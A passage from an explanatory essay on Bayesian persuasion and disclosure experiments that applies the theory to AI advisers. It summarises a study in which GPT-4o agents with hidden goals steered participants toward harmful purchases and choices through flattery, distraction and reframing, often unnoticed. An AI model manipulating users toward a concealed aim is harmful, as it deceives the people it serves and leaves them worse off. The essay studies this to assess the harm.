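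The theory assumes that the sender uses its best scheme. Under the same ban on false statements, a more skilful sender would have committed to sending no message for all the red balls and some of the blue ones, and the receiver would have lost most of her gain. The experiment therefore supports such bans when senders are ordinary people, but an AI system that plans its disclosures well might leave the receiver with much less.

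Senders went back on their announcements when they could. When any message was allowed and the announced rule applied 80% of the time, a Bayesian receiver's guesses would have had a correlation of 0.43 with the colour under the announced rules, but only 0.02 under the senders' private revisions. Receivers seem to have anticipated this. When the announcement was fully binding, they guessed red 40 percentage points more often after a "red" message that was strong evidence under the announced rule than after one that was weak evidence. When the announcement applied only 20% of the time, the difference was 6 points.

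### How well receivers used the evidence

In a supplement, Fréchette and colleagues report a simpler version of the experiment with full commitment, 70 students and two messages, "red" and "blue". Receivers guessed red more often when the evidence for red was stronger, but they were far from perfect Bayesians. The wording of the message influenced them, even though they could see the rule that produced it. When the correct posterior for red was at least one half, they guessed red 62% of the time after "red" and 38% after "blue".

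These mistakes are enough to break the guarantee. The sender's best scheme against a Bayesian says "red" for every red ball and half the blue ones. Suppose receivers guess red after 62% of these "red" messages and after 5% of the "blue" ones, which is how often they guessed red after a "blue" message with a posterior below one half. They are then right half the time after "red" and 95% of the time after "blue", so their overall accuracy is

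2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.95 = 65%.

They would have done slightly better by ignoring the sender.

However, a sender who knows that receivers respond this unevenly has a reason to offer stronger evidence. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that the best reply to the receivers in their main full-commitment sessions would produce a correlation of 0.60 with a Bayesian receiver, which means saying "blue" for about 63% of blue balls instead of half. Receivers with the response rates above would then be right about 70% of the time, compared with 75% for a perfect Bayesian facing the same sender. A careful receiver can therefore benefit from other receivers' mistakes if the sender cannot tell her apart from the others.

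The receivers differed a great deal. Most behaved as if they had a personal threshold, guessing red whenever the posterior was above it. About a quarter had thresholds within 5 percentage points of a Bayesian's, while some of the others demanded too much evidence and some too little. In the main sessions where senders could say anything and the announced rule applied only 20% of the time, every receiver who departed from the Bayesian benchmark was too trusting. These messages carried no useful information, so a receiver who believed "red" was right one time in three instead of two in three.

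Fréchette and colleagues also tested a higher standard of proof, with 72 students. They cut the reward for correctly guessing red to 67 cents, so that guessing red made sense only if the posterior for red was at least 75%. Senders responded with better evidence. The gap between the average posterior for red when the ball was red and when it was blue rose from 0.30 to 0.42, although the theory predicts 0.63. In theory, the receiver expects $1.33 with or without this extra information, because the sender again leaves her indifferent between guessing red and blue after the message "red". A stricter standard benefits her when she promises to apply it, but here it came from her payoffs.

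### Trusting silence

Unravelling requires the receiver to assume the worst when a sender who could prove something stays silent. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about receivers' responses were accurate on average, and senders who expected receivers to be less sceptical of silence tended to withhold more.

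This finding undermines the prediction that the receiver learns everything, but it does not necessarily take her below R_0. Suppose she mistakenly draws no conclusion from silence and keeps to her default action, but otherwise acts on what the sender has proved. She then does the same as she would have done alone whenever the sender is silent, and at least as well in every other case.

In the earlier example of used cars graded from 1 to 5, the buyer might only have to estimate each grade, with a loss equal to the square of her error. Without any certificates, she guesses 3 and her average loss is 2. If sellers with a 4 or a 5 show their certificates and she still guesses 3 when a seller shows none, her average loss is 1. Because she is naive, she gets only half of the possible gain, but she is still better off than she was without certificates.

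The buyer can end up worse off with certificates than without them if she pays what she thinks each car is worth. Without certificates, she breaks even on average because the bargains make up for the bad cars. With certificates, the good cars sell at full price, so nothing offsets what she overpays for the bad ones, and she loses 0.6 per car. The R_0 guarantee does not cover this case because the certificates change the prices she faces as well as her information. She may keep making this mistake for a long time, since few people buy cars often enough for feedback to correct it.

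### Advisers with a hidden goal

The receivers in these games knew what the sender wanted, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied people who did not. The researchers randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three AI agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first, neutral agent was told to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

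Each participant considered three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The harmful purchases included a product that probably did not exist, one that exceeded the budget and one with a low initial price but continuing fees. Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, talked to the agent for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

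Participants gave their first ratings before receiving any advice, so those ratings measure how they would have decided alone. The percentages in the table include both people who switched to the best option and people who stayed with it.

| Decision and agent | Favoured the best option afterwards | Best option's rating, before and after | Target's rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, neutral | 48% | 6.22, 7.22 | 5.53, 5.74 |
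| Purchase, hidden goal | 15% | 6.41, 5.81 | 5.54, 7.04 |
| Purchase, hidden goal and tactics | 16% | 6.49, 5.15 | 5.89, 7.55 |
| Emotional, neutral | 66% | 7.22, 8.25 | 6.11, 5.82 |
| Emotional, hidden goal | 37% | 6.88, 6.71 | 5.75, 7.19 |
| Emotional, hidden goal and tactics | 40% | 7.39, 7.11 | 5.99, 6.61 |

For purchases, participants with a manipulative agent did worse than they would have alone. On average, they rated the best option above the agent's target before the conversation and well below it afterwards. Only about 15% still favoured the best option, whereas picking one of the four options at random would select it 25% of the time. Since R_0 is at least what a random choice achieves, these participants fell below R_0 whatever they knew at the start.

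For emotional decisions, the comparison with deciding alone is less clear. The best option's rating fell by only 0.17 and 0.28 points, which is small given that individual ratings typically varied by more than 2 points. The target's rating rose by more, and with the simpler manipulative agent it ended higher than the best option's. The loss compared with a neutral adviser is much clearer, because participants who talked to the neutral agent raised their rating of the best option by a full point.

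Sabour and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the share of cases in which participants made a "negative shift". For purchases, this was 61% with the hidden goal, 60% with the added tactics and 28% with the neutral agent. For emotional decisions, it was 42%, 42% and 13%. The figures for purchases differ slightly between the abstract and the results. A negative shift can be a move from one harmful option to another, so these percentages do not show how many people gave up the best option.

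Participants could see all four options, and the manipulative agents mainly changed how participants interpreted them, as the promoter did by giving a false account of a start-up record. When the agent with the tactics discussed purchases, 30% of its replies tried to create pleasant associations with the target, 23% diverted attention from drawbacks, 16% presented disadvantages as benefits, and only 4% made up evidence. A rule against false statements would therefore not have prohibited most of its methods.

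The list of tactics made little difference to how often people made negative shifts, so a hidden goal was enough by itself. Few participants noticed the goal. For purchases, 87% of participants who used the simpler manipulative agent found it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them. With the added tactics, 79% found the agent helpful and 29% mentioned such signs. The R_0 guarantee requires the receiver to know the sender's scheme, and most of these participants didn't suspect there was one.

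The experiment may exaggerate the harm in some ways and understate it in others. Participants received about £8 however well they chose, so they had little reason to check the advice, and they could not look up reviews or ask a friend. The scoring system also made the agents close to hostile. An agent got 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one, whereas an assistant that earned a commission on one product would have no reason to prefer the other harmful ones. But the researchers excluded people with physical or mental health conditions, who might be easier to manipulate.

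### Changed minds and worse decisions

Many other studies measure whether AI systems can change people's opinions or persuade them to give money to charity. These studies show that a system has influence, but they cannot show that it made anyone worse off. A person who donates $10 after a conversation may regret the gift, or she may have learnt about a cause she is glad to support. To measure a loss, researchers need to know which choice was better for her and what she would have chosen without the conversation.

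Sabour and colleagues could measure a loss because they wrote the options and decided in advance which was best. This works well when a product exceeds the user's stated budget. It is more disputable for an emotional problem, where someone might have good reasons to walk away from a conflict instead of confronting it.

### Language models as senders

A language model with its own objective might be better at designing a scheme than the students in the guessing game. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the Bayesian persuasion model to benchmark how well language models persuade. The benchmark covers settings where the aim is to change opinions, so a high score is evidence of influence but not of a loss to the receiver.

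*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) uses language models to search for good signalling schemes in ordinary language. It argues that the usual methods fail there because the number of possible messages is unlimited and their meaning depends on context. Wording makes no difference to a perfect Bayesian who knows the scheme, but some students' reactions to the word "red" itself suggest that wording gives a sender additional influence over real people.

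*Information Bargaining* compared language models' behaviour directly with the theory by having them play persuasion games in 87 settings, 62 of which have a clear theoretical solution. Only two of the five models evaluated, the reasoning models o3 from OpenAI and R1 from DeepSeek, gave answers that correlated closely enough with the published solutions to pass the paper's test. The researchers then used these two to study long-term persuasion and found that they behaved much as they did in long-term bargaining.

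A high correlation with the theory does not show how well the receiver does. Suppose a claim is true with probability p, where p is below one half. The sender's best scheme endorses a false claim with probability p/(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.2, 0.43 at p = 0.3 and 0.67 at p = 0.4. If one model always uses a probability 0.05 lower than this and another always uses one 0.05 higher, both models' answers correlate perfectly with the theory.

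At p = 0.3, the first model still persuades a Bayesian receiver, who is now right 73.5% of the time instead of 70%. The second model's endorsement raises her probability only to 0.47, so she guesses "no" every time and is right 70% of the time. The first model gets slightly fewer "yes" guesses than the best scheme would, and the second gets none. Neither harms a receiver who understands the scheme, but a person who believes every endorsement would be right only about 66% of the time with the second model, below the 70% she would get alone.

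The games in *Information Bargaining* also differ from ordinary use because the models received a description of the game and its payoffs. A model that can solve such a problem when asked may not apply the solution when it answers a customer's question, and its answers may vary too much for users to learn any fixed scheme. The two models were selected as the best matches to the theory, so they are a poor guide to how models behave in general.

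Newer models have since replaced all the models named in these experiments. If the newer ones come closer to the sender's best scheme, receivers will lose the gains from a sender's mistakes.
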